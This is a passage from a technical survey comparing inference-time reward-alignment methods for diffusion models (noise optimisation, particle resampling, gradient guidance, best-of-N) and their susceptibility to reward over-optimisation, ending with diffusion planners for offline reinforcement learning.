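As with zero-order search, checking the length of the noise vector does little to limit this. In 16,384 dimensions, adding 10 to one component increases the typical length only from 128 to about 128.4, while random draws have a standard deviation of 0.7. ReNO includes a term that favours noise of a typical length:

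K(z) = (d − 1) · log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

where d is the number of components. For a vector of typical length, the shift lowers K by about 0.15 while the reward rises by 10. Rescaling the vector to its usual length, as some methods do after each update, reduces the shifted component only from 10 to 9.97.

### Keeping the noise typical

Tang and colleagues show what can happen when the noise becomes atypical. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck and used the image's average brightness as the reward. The duck looked blue after about 20 updates and white after 50. They attribute such failures to the network's training on Gaussian noise, because the network can make large errors on vectors that random sampling would almost never produce.

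Probability density is no guide to which vectors are safe. The all-zero vector has the highest density of all, but a random draw is never close to it, and Stable Diffusion turns it into an image with nothing recognisable. DNO's probability regularisation therefore tests whether the noise has the statistics of a random draw. It cuts z into m pieces of k components each, with k = 2 by default, and computes two numbers:

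- M₁, the length of the average piece
- M₂, the distance between the average of each piece's outer product with itself and the identity matrix

Both are close to zero for Gaussian noise. Standard inequalities bound the probability that a random draw would give values at least this large:

p₁ = min{ 1, 2 · exp(−m · M₁² / (2k)) }

p₂ = min{ 1, 2 · exp(−(m/2) · max{0, √(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m)}²) }

Shuffling the components of Gaussian noise does not change its distribution, so the method averages over random shuffles and maximises

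r(G(z)) + γ · E[ log p₁ + log p₂ ]

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In tests with brightness or darkness rewards that contradicted the prompt, regularisation slowed the optimisation slightly but kept the images much closer to the prompt. With Aesthetic Score as the reward, it prevented a decline in two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and PickScore.

Whether the penalty detects a shift depends on the shift's direction. If a shift of length 10 is spread evenly over all 16,384 components, each rises by only 0.08, but p₁ falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which makes the penalty about 24 at γ = 1. If the whole shift is in one component, the penalty hardly changes, although the KL divergence is 50 nats in both cases.

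The average over shuffles also depends only on the noise's values, not their positions, so noise with typical values arranged in smooth patches can pass the test. *StressDream* (2026), which optimises the noise of video models, adds a penalty for noise whose energy is spread unevenly over spatial frequencies. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses a similar penalty and proves, under assumptions about the noise's spectrum, that reducing the penalty also raises bounds like p₁ and p₂.

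Another approach is to sample the noise from a suitable distribution instead of maximising the reward. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes the target as the Gaussian density tilted towards high rewards, that is, multiplied by exp(λ · r(G(z))). Passing this noise through a deterministic generator gives exactly the reward-tilted distribution of images, because the weight depends only on the finished image. Langevin dynamics samples from the target by repeating

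z ← z + η · (λ · ∇r(G(z)) − z) + √(2η) · (fresh Gaussian noise)

with a small step size η. Without the reward term, these updates would leave the noise Gaussian. The method is exact only in the limit of small steps and long runs, and it moves slowly between separate modes.

### Penalising changes in the image

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that constraining the noise is not enough, because two nearby noise vectors can lead to very different images. Their proof uses a simple sampler that multiplies its state by θ at each of T steps and adds noise with standard deviation σ. For starting points z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the output distributions is

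(z₁ − z₂)² · θ^(2T) · (θ² − 1) / (2σ² · (θ^(2T) − 1))

The factor multiplying (z₁ − z₂)² grows without limit as θ increases, so no single bound on the noise distance works for every generator. But for any fixed θ and σ, the divergence goes to zero as the two starting points approach each other.

The proof also does not directly address DNO's penalty, which does not keep z near its starting point. Two unrelated Gaussian vectors usually give very different images, and both images can be ordinary. By the data-processing inequality, the distribution of images cannot be further from the base distribution than the distribution of optimised noise is from the Gaussian. DNO's weakness is that it tests one vector at a time, and a single vector can look like an ordinary Gaussian sample even when the distribution of optimised noise has shifted by 50 nats.

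MIRA adds a penalty computed along the sampling path and minimises

−r(x₀) + β · (S₀ − S), where S = Σₜ σₜ² · ‖score at xₜ‖²

S is the sum along the path that starts at the current noise, and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. Zhai and colleagues derive the penalty by approximating the KL divergence between the two distributions of sampling paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the images. The approximation is loose, since S₀ − S can be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Their algorithm also computes S₀ only once, so S₀ is a constant and does not affect the gradient. In practice the penalty favours large scores along the path and does not pull the image back towards the original. Its justification therefore has to come from the experiments.

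In the main experiment, Zhai and colleagues optimised the Aesthetic Score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images for 45 animal prompts. GPT-4o compared pairs of images and chose the one with the higher reward, provided it still followed the prompt. The last column gives how often GPT-4o preferred each method's image to the unoptimised one.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Preferred to base model |
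|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO had by far the highest Aesthetic Score, but the judge preferred the unoptimised images more often than not. It also chose MIRA over DNO 80% of the time. Its instructions may have favoured MIRA, because they also told it to avoid vivid colours, extreme sharpening and missing texture, which are typical flaws of DNO's images. But 100 volunteers, asked only which image they would rather receive, also preferred MIRA to DNO in 80.3% of comparisons. With HPSv2 as the reward on newer models, MIRA's win rate was lower, at 55.8% against DNO on SDXL and 63.4% against ReNO on SDXL-Turbo.

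MIRA's images also stayed closer to the base model's than DNO's did. On CMMD, which measures the distance between sets of images, MIRA scored 0.063 and DNO 0.281. But MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score by only 0.28, while DNO raised it by 3.68, and almost any method that optimises so little would stay close to the base model. A fairer test would stop DNO once it reached the same reward as MIRA. Zhai and colleagues themselves note that early stopping preserves CLIPScore.

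For Aesthetic Score, best-of-50 achieved a larger gain than MIRA in about a third of the time. Given equal time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to best-of-50 for about half of the prompts (24 of 45). Optimisation is more useful when the base model rarely produces what the reward favours. With brightness as the reward, the base model scored −0.12, best-of-50 reached 0.11 and MIRA reached 0.81. The judge preferred MIRA to best-of-50 in 82% of these comparisons at equal time.

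### Rewards without a gradient

The sampler is differentiable even when the reward is not, and DNO can make use of this. Tang and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the gradient:

- ZO-SGD changes the noise slightly in random directions, scores the resulting images, and estimates the gradient of the whole function r(G(z)) without any backpropagation.
- Hybrid-1 adds random pixel noise to the finished image to estimate the reward's gradient there, then backpropagates the estimate through the sampler.
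- Hybrid-2 makes small changes to the noise, generates new images x′, and averages (r(x′) − r(x)) · (x′ − x), where x is the current image. It then backpropagates this average through the sampler.

Hybrid-2 was fastest for both rewards tested, JPEG file size and Aesthetic Score treated as a black box. Hybrid-1 did badly on Aesthetic Score, probably because that scorer is unreliable on images with added pixel noise. Hybrid-2 scores only images the generator can produce.

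For small changes, the average in Hybrid-2 is proportional to JJᵀ∇r, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the noise. Tang and colleagues treat it as proportional to ∇r, which is not quite right, but the resulting update still points in a direction that increases r. The estimate favours changes that the generator makes easily. However, optimisation with the true gradient of Aesthetic Score needed far fewer updates than with any of the estimates.

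### Gradients compared with search

Ma and colleagues report ImageNet results that seem to conflict with DNO's large gains. They optimised only the initial noise, using the gradient of a classifier's score for the intended class, computed through a deterministic sampler. With roughly equal computation, this first-order search initially improved faster than zero-order search but had no clear advantage as the budget grew.

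Several differences could explain this. Ma and colleagues mostly judged their ImageNet searches by FID and Inception Score, whereas DNO's table reports the reward that DNO maximises. DNO also adjusts the noise at all 50 steps, which gave it much faster gains than adjusting the initial noise alone.

The step size matters too, and Ma and colleagues chose theirs to match zero-order search. In the Gaussian example, each move of zero-order search with two neighbours requires generating two images and gains at most 0.056, or 0.028 per image. A gradient update of size 0.1 gains 0.1 and takes about as much compute as generating three images, so it gains about 0.033 per image. The two methods are almost equally efficient at this step size, but doubling the gradient step doubles the gain for the same compute. The largest step for which the gradient remains reliable depends on the generator and the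 reward.

In a more recent comparison, *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, Chang and Ye (2026) optimised PickScore on two few-step generators and measured ImageReward as a held-out reward. ReNO, ORIGEN (which uses Langevin dynamics) and MoNO follow the reward's gradient, while their own method, ZeNOVA, estimates a direction from reward values alone.

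| Method | SDXL-Turbo: PickScore | SDXL-Turbo: ImageReward | DMD2: PickScore | DMD2: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 21.54 | 0.53 | 20.45 | 0.34 |
| Best-of-N | 23.19 | 0.89 | 22.05 | 0.89 |
| ReNO | 25.10 | 0.78 | 23.40 | 0.54 |
| ORIGEN | 24.23 | 0.93 | 21.86 | 0.25 |
| MoNO | 24.63 | 0.77 | 23.15 | 0.36 |
| ZeNOVA | 23.46 | 1.03 | 22.64 | 0.92 |

ReNO and MoNO had the highest PickScores on both generators but lower ImageReward than best-of-N. Most of the gradient methods still improved on the unoptimised images, so part of their gain was real. The test put ReNO at a disadvantage by optimising a single reward, because ReNO relies on combining several. ImageReward is also a preference model, so it may share some of PickScore's flaws.

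Gradients do not always produce higher rewards. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, compared methods using the same number of generated images for each, without counting the extra compute for backpropagation. On DMD2, their gradient-free method reached a PickScore of 22.68, compared with 22.29 for best-of-N and 21.83 for the gradient-based ORIGEN. On LCM, another one-step generator, ORIGEN lowered the Aesthetic Score from 4.59 to 4.45.

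Kim and colleagues attribute such failures to gradients that reflect only local changes in the reward. In a two-dimensional test with three modes, 67% of samples from the reward-tilted distribution fell in the most common mode. Their method put 70% of samples there. Gradient updates put only 38% there, because the gradient tended to move each sample to a nearby mode even when a better one was further away.

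## Resampling during generation, and comparisons under a shared reward

Best-of-N finishes every sample it starts, even those that look poor halfway through. Particle resampling replaces weak samples midway with copies of better ones, so the remaining computation goes to the more promising samples. It can also correct errors in gradient guidance, and several recent methods combine the two.

### The algorithm

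Statisticians know the technique as sequential Monte Carlo and call the partly generated samples particles. With k particles it works as follows:

1. Draw k noise vectors and denoise them in parallel with a sampler that adds fresh noise.
2. At a chosen step, forecast each particle's final reward, usually by scoring its estimated clean image x̂₀.
3. Give each particle the weight exp(λ · (forecast − previous forecast)). The first time, the previous forecast counts as zero.
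4. Draw k particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Some particles now appear several times and others have gone.
5. Continue denoising, and repeat steps 2 to 4 at later chosen steps. At the end, use the actual reward instead of a forecast.

Suppose that four particles have forecasts of 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and that λ = 1.

| Particle | Forecast | Weight | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
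|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 8% | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 21% | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 7.39 | 58% | 2.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.65 | 13% | 0.5 |

Suppose the four draws give one B and three Cs. Fresh noise sends the three copies of C in different directions. At the next resampling step, B's forecast is 2.5 and the copies of C have forecasts of 1.8, 2.2 and 1.0. The weights depend only on the change in each forecast, because C already received its extra copies for the early forecast of 2. B has gained 1.5, so its weight is 4.48, while the copies of C get 0.82, 1.22 and 0.37. Each draw now picks B 65% of the time.

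### Many particles and few

Along any path from noise to image, the weights multiply to exp(λ · final reward), because each forecast is added once and subtracted once in the exponent. The finished particles therefore converge to the reward-tilted distribution as k grows, however bad the forecasts are, and the forecasts affect only how many particles this takes.

With few particles, bad forecasts do lasting damage, because a dropped particle cannot return. If C's first forecast had been 0.5 instead of 2, the chance that all four draws missed it would have been 34% instead of 3%. Forecasts are least reliable early in sampling. *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2025) forecasts rewards by finishing each image with a 20-step deterministic sampler, which is more accurate than scoring x̂₀. The standard deviation of the forecast error was still 0.40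 at a high noise level, compared with 0.08 at a low one.

Copying also reduces variety, even when the rewards are all equal. With four equal weights, any given pair of new particles shares a parent a quarter of the time. After five rounds of resampling, the chance that the pair still descends from different starting points is 0.75⁵, or 24%. A larger λ makes this loss much worse. With λ = 10 in the example above, C would take all four places 99.98% of the time. A standard remedy is to resample only when the weights have become very uneven.

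Copies of a sample need fresh noise to diverge, so *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), which steers the protein-structure model Boltz-2, resamples only at steps where the model adds noise.

### Feynman–Kac steering

In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) showed that the weights in step 3 can be replaced by any others that multiply to exp(λ · reward) along each path, without changing the limit. They named the framework after the Feynman–Kac formula, which concerns weighted averages over random paths.

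Their main alternative weights each particle by exp(λ · its highest forecast so far), and the final weight divides out the earlier ones. They proposed it because ImageReward has a maximum of about 2. A particle that reaches 2 early cannot improve, so the difference rule gives it less weight than particles that are still improving. With four particles, SDXL's average GenEval score was 0.633 under the maximum rule and 0.603 under the difference rule.

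The maximum rule also made the particles more alike. It counts a good early forecast again at every resampling step, and the final weight can undo this only if the remaining particles still differ. With four particles, the rule therefore probably selects more strongly than λ implies.

Improving the forecasts can help more than improving the rule. In a test on ImageNet classes that also used gradients, replacing a classifier that scored x̂₀ with one trained on noisy images raised the mean probability of the intended class from 0.59 to 0.88 under the difference rule. Switching to the maximum rule while still scoring x̂₀ raised it only to 0.65.

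Some text diffusion models start from masked tokens and fill them in, so an average of the possible clean texts has no meaning. *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes the usual way to forecast a particle's final reward, which is to draw several completions of the particle and take the logarithm of the average exp(reward).

### Correcting gradients with weights

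Resampling can only choose among the particles that the sampler produces. Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), from Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, uses the reward's gradient to produce better ones. Each particle takes a guided step, and its weight then accounts for the guidance:

weight = exp(λ · change in forecast) × (base model's density for the step) / (guided sampler's density for the step)

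If a one-dimensional step has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base model, and λ times the reward's slope is 1, the guided step has mean 1. For a step that lands at x, the ratio of densities is exp(½ − x). If the reward rises as its slope predicts, the first factor is exp(x) and every particle has the same weight, exp(½), so resampling has nothing to correct. If the reward has levelled off, the first factor is 1. A particle that moved to 1.5 has a weight of 0.37, while one that stayed at 0 has a weight of 1.65, so resampling favours the particles that moved less.

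With unlimited particles, this correction removes the plug-in bias of ordinary guidance, but not flaws in the reward.

DAS also uses tempering, which multiplies λ by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during sampling, so the unreliable early forecasts have little effect. The factor after j steps is (1 + γ)^j − 1, which reaches 1 after about 90 steps when γ = 0.008. Kim, Kim and Park prove that, for large k, tempering never increases their upper bound on the method's variance.

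Tempering made a large practical difference when Aesthetic Score was optimised on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Four or eight particles were enough for high scores on both Aesthetic Score and the held-out ImageReward, whereas the untempered version had a low ImageReward even with 32. Weights that are correct in the limit therefore do not prevent over-optimisation with a realistic number of particles.

### Mixing noise vectors

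Yeh and colleagues' method, Demon, neither copies particles nor backpropagates. At each denoising step it draws K noise vectors, usually 16, tries each one and scores the image to which it would lead. It then adds the vectors together, with weights

bₖ = tanh( (reward of vector k − average reward) / τ )

and rescales the sum to the typical length of Gaussian noise. The sampler takes its actual step with this mixture. A vector that led to a below-average reward has a negative weight, so the mixture includes its opposite. The temperature τ is usually the standard deviation of the K rewards.

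Demon works with rewards that have no gradient, including choices by a person or a commercial vision-language model, but it is still close to a gradient method. For small steps, a reward changes by roughly its slope times the noise, so adding up the noise vectors weighted by their rewards gives, on average, an estimate of the gradient. This estimate compares steps as large as the sampler's own noise, so very fine patterns in the reward should affect it less than they affect an exact gradient.

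### Hybrids of selection and guidance

Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) introduce UniCoDe in *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*. It combines gradients and selection more simply than DAS, running four samples in parallel. For Aesthetic Score, it moves each sample along the reward's gradient every five steps, then scores the x̂₀ estimates. It either copies the best sample into all four places or draws samples with probabilities that increase with the score. The weights do not correct for the guided steps, so UniCoDe is not guaranteed to reach the reward-tilted distribution even with unlimited samples. Without the gradient, it becomes CoDe, an earlier form of blockwise best-of-N.

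Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, replace the reward's gradient with a comparison between finished images. Their method, LiDAR, first generates a set of rough images, for example 50 images with five denoising steps each, and scores them. It then generates the real image and steers it towards the better rough ones. If x is a clean image plus noise with standard deviation σ, the guidance term is

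(1/σ²) · Σᵢ (vᵢ − wᵢ) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is a rough image with reward rᵢ. The weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)), and vᵢ is proportional to wᵢ · exp(λ · rᵢ). Each set of weights adds up to one. So wᵢ estimates how likely x is to become image i, and vᵢ gives the same estimate under the reward-tilted distribution.

For example, let the rough outputs be −1 with reward 0 and +1 with reward 1, and let x = 0, σ = 1 and λ = 1. Then both values of w are 0.5, the values of v are 0.27 and 0.73, and the guidance is 0.46 towards +1. The guidance uses the reward's values but not its gradient, so it works even if the reward is a step function. LiDAR can therefore steer towards a better mode when one-particle plug-in guidance has no gradient to follow, if some rough image has already reached that mode.

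The formula is exact with unlimited rough images from the base distribution, but in practice the rough images are few and come from a coarser sampler. Kim, Shin and colleagues also set λ to 5,000, so a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the relative weight by e⁵⁰. The guidance therefore points mostly towards the few rough images with the highest rewards, instead of producing samples from a moderately tilted version of the base distribution.

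Best-of-N Guidance (BoNG), from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), needs no rough images. It generates N images together. At certain steps it scores every x̂₀ and pulls the other samples towards the current winner:

new target for sample i = x̂₀ of sample i + s · (x̂₀ of the winner − x̂₀ of sample i)

Suppose four one-number samples have estimates of −1, 0, 1 and 3, and the third has the highest reward. With s = 0.5, their new targets are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The third sample's target is the same as its estimate. The others keep their own noise, so they do not become copies.

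The BoNG paper proves that this pull is the limit, as λ grows, of an estimate of the exact guidance term. But the estimate treats the N current values of x̂₀ as independent finished images, and in the limit it does not account for whether sample i could plausibly turn into the winner. The theorem therefore gives a derivation of the method but does not show that it samples from the reward-tilted distribution. The timing also needs tuning for each model, because early on x̂₀ is too blurry to judge, and later the main features of the image are already fixed.

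### Equal numbers of samples

Several papers compare these methods on a shared reward, and the ranking depends on whether they hold the number of samples, the time or the reward equal. None holds the KL divergence from the base model equal.

Singhal and colleagues compared methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the target. The table gives the scores of the highest-reward image from each run. GenEval and HPS are held-out measures.

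| Method | ImageReward (target) | GenEval | HPS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.245 | 2.4 s |
| Best-of-4 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.265 | – |
| Resampling, 4 particles | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.263 | 8.1 s |
| Gradient guidance, one sample | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 20 s |
| Gradients and resampling, 4 particles | 1.29 | 0.56 | 0.268 | 55 s |

Gradient guidance raised ImageReward by 0.48 but barely changed the held-out scores, while adding gradients to resampling improved all three. With four samples each, resampling beat best-of-4 on ImageReward and GenEval for all four Stable Diffusion models, but its lead on GenEval was at most 0.022. Selection alone accounts for most of the improvement over a single sample. Resampling raised the GenEval score of the 0.8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.629, and best-of-4 raised it to 0.617. Both are above the 0.557 of a single sample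 from the much larger SDXL.

Kim, Shin and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods depends on N. They also used ImageReward and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and returned the best particle at the end.

| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Resampling | 0.34 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.44 |

Two or four particles are apparently too few to discard any based on a forecast. The results also depend on the sampler settings. The BoNG paper, by an overlapping team, reports the same 0.74 for best-of-4 on this model but 0.83 for resampling with four particles. That result used a noisy 100-step sampler. With a 50-step DDIM sampler, resampling reached 0.64 and best-of-4 reached 0.68. DDIM is normally deterministic, so copied particles would not diverge. Singhal and colleagues also used DDIM, but with added noise.

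BoNG had the highest ImageReward in 11 of the paper's 12 comparisons with best-of-N and resampling, but the highest GenEval score in only six. On SDXL with DDIM, it had the highest ImageReward and the lowest GenEval score at every N. The gaps in GenEval were below 0.01, so this is at most weak evidence that BoNG exploits the reward. In a separate test with HPSv2 as the target and N = 4, BoNG raised the average GenEval score of the four images from 0.427 to 0.487, but the best image's score fell from 0.517 to 0.514. The method seems to help most when a user wants several good images.

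Resampling has a much bigger advantage when the base model rarely produces high-reward samples. Singhal and colleagues steered SSD-LM, a text diffusion model, towards toxic text to test whether the method could expose rare harmful behaviour. They used a second classifier as the held-out measure. Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, is computed with GPT-2 XL, and the last column gives the share of distinct words.

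| Method | Toxic, target classifier | Toxic, held-out classifier | Perplexity | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.4% | 1.2% | 23.2 | 46% |
| Best-of-8 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 23.0 | 46% |
| Gradient guidance | 22.3% | 22.6% | 40.3 | 53% |
| Resampling, 8 particles | 25.0% | 29.7% | 23.9 | 45% |
| Resampling, 8 particles, trained forecast | 39.0% | 38.0% | 26.9 | 45% |

Best-of-8 had few toxic samples to choose from, while resampling could build on openings that were only starting to turn toxic. Gradient guidance also did far better than best-of-8, and its gain also appeared on the held-out classifier. However, it made the text less fluent, which neither classifier measured.

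More accurate forecasts sometimes raised the target score more than the held-out score. Singhal and colleagues increased the number of completions per forecast from 4 to 16 in MDLM, a text model that fills in masked tokens. The share of outputs classified as toxic rose from 53.4% to 64.7% with the target classifier, but only from 48.3% to 51.7% with the held-out one.

### Equal time

Comparing methods at equal numbers of samples favours gradient methods and, to a lesser extent, resampling, because both do more computation per sample. Singhal and colleagues spent 20 seconds on one guided image, enough time to generate about eight ordinary ones. In Kim, Shin and colleagues' tests, best-of-8 raised ImageReward by 0.95, twice the gain from guidance. Combining gradients and resampling took 55 seconds, enough time for about 23 ordinary images. The combination gained 1.10, while best-of-16 gained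 1.13 and best-of-32 gained 1.26. This comparison is rough because the prompts and samplers differed, but it suggests that the combination's clear lead at equal N would shrink or disappear at equal time. Comparing by measured time also favoured best-of-N in Rawal and colleagues' experiments, where it beat a resampling search that had to score images repeatedly.

Yeh and colleagues compared Demon, best-of-N and DOODL on Stable Diffusion 1.4, allowing each method 18 minutes per image. DOODL optimises the noise by gradient. With Aesthetic Score as the target, Demon reached 7.35, best-of-N 6.32 and DOODL 5.59, compared with 5.34 for the base model. ImageReward, which was held out, hardly changed under Demon (from 0.00 to −0.03) but fell to −0.68 under DOODL. Best-of-N has no comparable held-out figure because the paper appears to pick a different best image for each reward.

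Gradients did much better in Goyal and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The numbers in the next table are relative to the unguided model. CMMD measures how far the images are from the base model's, and text match is a CLIP score for the prompt.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | CMMD | Text match | Time | PickScore | CMMD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDe, 4 samples | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.001 | 22 | 1.054 | 1.22 | 5.7 |
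| CoDe, 40 samples | 1.19 | 1.92 | 1.003 | 180 | 1.107 | 1.61 | 51 |
| FreeDoM (gradients only) | 1.27 | 3.14 | 0.983 | – | 1.044 | 1.52 | – |
| UniCoDe, 4 samples | 1.60 | 3.24 | 1.003 | 37 | 1.116 | 1.47 | 13.5 |

With PickScore as the target, four guided samples achieved a higher reward than 40 unguided ones, stayed closer to the base model and took about a quarter of the time. With Aesthetic Score, UniCoDe gained three times as much reward as 40-sample CoDe in a fifth of the time, but moved considerably further from the base model. Goyal and colleagues say that this was not reward hacking, since the images still matched their prompts. The match is some reassurance, but the aesthetic scorer also uses CLIP features, so a CLIP score is not a fully independent check. And because UniCoDe reached a much higher reward, we cannot tell from the table whether selection would have moved as far from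 the base model to reach the same reward. The comparison of MIRA with DNO has the same problem.

With Aesthetic Score as the reward, FreeDoM and UniCoDe ended up at nearly the same distance from the base model, but UniCoDe's gain in reward was more than twice as large and its samples matched the text better. This suggests that selecting among guided samples gives better results than guidance alone at a similar distance from the base model.

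The advantage depends on having the reward's actual gradient. With JPEG file size as the reward, UniCoDe had to estimate the gradient from reward values. It matched the reward that CoDe reached with 40 samples (3.22 times the base model's), but it took five times as long and moved slightly further from the base model.

LiDAR and BoNG score similarly when given the same amount of time. When each had about eight seconds to generate four images, the best image from BoNG had an ImageReward of 0.89 and a GenEval score of 0.555, and the best from LiDAR had 0.87 and 0.549.

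### Equal reward, and whether gradients are easier to exploit

Comparing held-out scores at the same target reward best shows which method exploits the reward more. Few papers set out to do this, but some report results that allow it. Kim, Shin and colleagues tested two gradient methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the target. Universal Guidance adds the usual gradient to the noisy image, while DATE also uses gradients to adjust the prompt's embedding. The BoNG paper repeats their scores and adds its own method and a simple baseline that drops the worst of five images. Every score is an average over four images.

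| Method | ImageReward (target) | CLIPScore | HPS | GenEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.00 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.426 | 7.1 s |
| Best 4 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.275 | – | 0.453 | 8.8 s |
| Universal Guidance | 0.33 | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.355 | 58.4 s |
| DATE | 0.36 | 0.274 | 0.267 | 0.438 | 32.9 s |
| LiDAR | 0.38 | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.478 | 13.4 s |
| BoNG | 0.51 | 0.280 | – | 0.511 | 8.1 s |

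Universal Guidance, DATE and LiDAR reached similar target rewards, but only Universal Guidance made the held-out scores worse. Its GenEval score fell well below that of the unguided model, which is clear reward exploitation. DATE used gradients from the same reward and slightly improved every held-out score, probably because it alters the prompt and so still produces an image that the model would generate for some prompt. Universal Guidance changes the noisy image directly, which doesn't ensure this. With a 50-step sampler, however, DATE lowered HPS from 0.270 to 0.261 and GenEval from 0.423 to 0.419.

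Kim, Shin and colleagues attribute LiDAR's better held-out scores to a correlation among its rough images. Those with a high ImageReward tend to score well on the other measures too, so moving towards them improves all the scores. The same reasoning applies to best-of-N. A gradient, however, can raise the reward in directions along which ordinary samples hardly vary, and there the correlation need not hold.

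Another comparison at nearly equal reward favours gradients. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, UniCoDe reached a PickScore of 1.091 times the base model's, and CoDe with 30 samples reached 1.092 times. UniCoDe had a lower CMMD (3.96 against 4.42), took about a quarter of the time, and matched the text almost equally well (1.010 against 1.012).

In a third case, Kim, Kim and Park compared DAS with SEIKO, which fine-tunes the generator by backpropagation. Each method could query the aesthetic scorer only 1,024 times and used the resulting scores to learn a differentiable substitute for it.

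| Method | Aesthetic Score (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 6.88 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| DAS | 6.77 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The target scores are close, but DAS did far better on everything else. Both methods follow gradients, so gradients alone cannot explain SEIKO's losses. In Kim, Kim and Park's main experiments, DAS also combined high target rewards with good held-out scores and diversity, while three gradient guidance methods preserved held-out scores but gained little target reward. Those experiments did not include best-of-N, so they cannot show how much of the benefit selection alone would have provided.

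Several authors nevertheless state that using gradients in itself makes reward hacking more likely. The BoNG paper calls gradient guidance "prone to reward hacking", but does not isolate the effect of using gradients in any experiment, and the DATE results in its table do not fit the claim. Kim, Shin and colleagues make a similar statement about gradient guidance in general, although their evidence comes mainly from Universal Guidance. Yeh and colleagues attribute Demon's resistance to reward hacking to its lack of backpropagation, but their experiment compared Demon with only one gradient-based noise optimiser, run at its recommended settings, and matched the two methods on time but not on reward.

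## Selection and guidance in diffusion planners

Most of the experiments so far were on images, where even a held-out reward is only indirect evidence of quality. Robot plans are easier to judge, because one can run the chosen plan in a simulator and measure its reward.

### How a diffusion planner acts

A diffusion planner learns from a fixed record of the states a robot passed through, the actions it took and the rewards it received. Learning from such a dataset, without new trials, is called offline reinforcement learning. The model denoises a whole stretch of future states together, sometimes with the actions between them, much as an image model denoises all the pixels together. Holding the first state fixed at the robot's current state makes every sampled plan start there.

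The base distribution reproduces good and bad behaviour roughly as often as the data contain them. The objective comes from a critic, or value function, a network that estimates a plan's return:

R = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 5% of an immediate one. The critic's estimate is the proxy reward, and the return that the robot goes on to earn is the true reward. The robot usually takes only the first action of the plan, observes the new state and plans again.

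Diffuser (Janner et al., 2022) guides the plan with the critic's gradient g during denoising. Each step samples from a Gaussian with mean μ + α · Σ · g, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the unguided step and α sets the guidance strength.

The alternative is to sample plans freely and execute the one that the critic rates highest. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, built a planner called Diffusion Veteran that works this way:

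1. Generate N plans from the current state without guidance, usually with N = 50.
2. Score each plan with the critic and keep the best.
3. Use a separate inverse dynamics model to find an action that leads from the current state to the next state in the plan.
4. Take that action and return to step 1.

This is best-of-N applied at every decision. Choosing one of 50 plans shifts the distribution of the next action by at most 2.9 nats from what a random plan would give. These shifts add up, as in blockwise best-of-N, so over 100 actions the robot's behaviour can shift by up to about 290 nats.

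### The controlled comparison

Lu and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models. They first searched for the best combination of components, which became Diffusion Veteran, and then changed one component at a time. The tasks came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. On its scoring scale, random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100, though a planner can exceed 100. In Maze2D a point moves through a maze, in AntMaze a simulated four-legged robot walks through one, and in Franka Kitchen a robot arm completes a series of household tasks.

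The comparison covered selection, classifier guidance with the critic's gradient, and classifier-free guidance, in which the diffusion model takes a target return as an input. The table gives each method's average score over 500 episodes per task, at whichever planning stride worked best for it. The stride is the number of simulator steps between consecutive states in a plan.

| Tasks | Selection | Critic's gradient | Classifier-free guidance | None |
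|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 163.6 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze | 83.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
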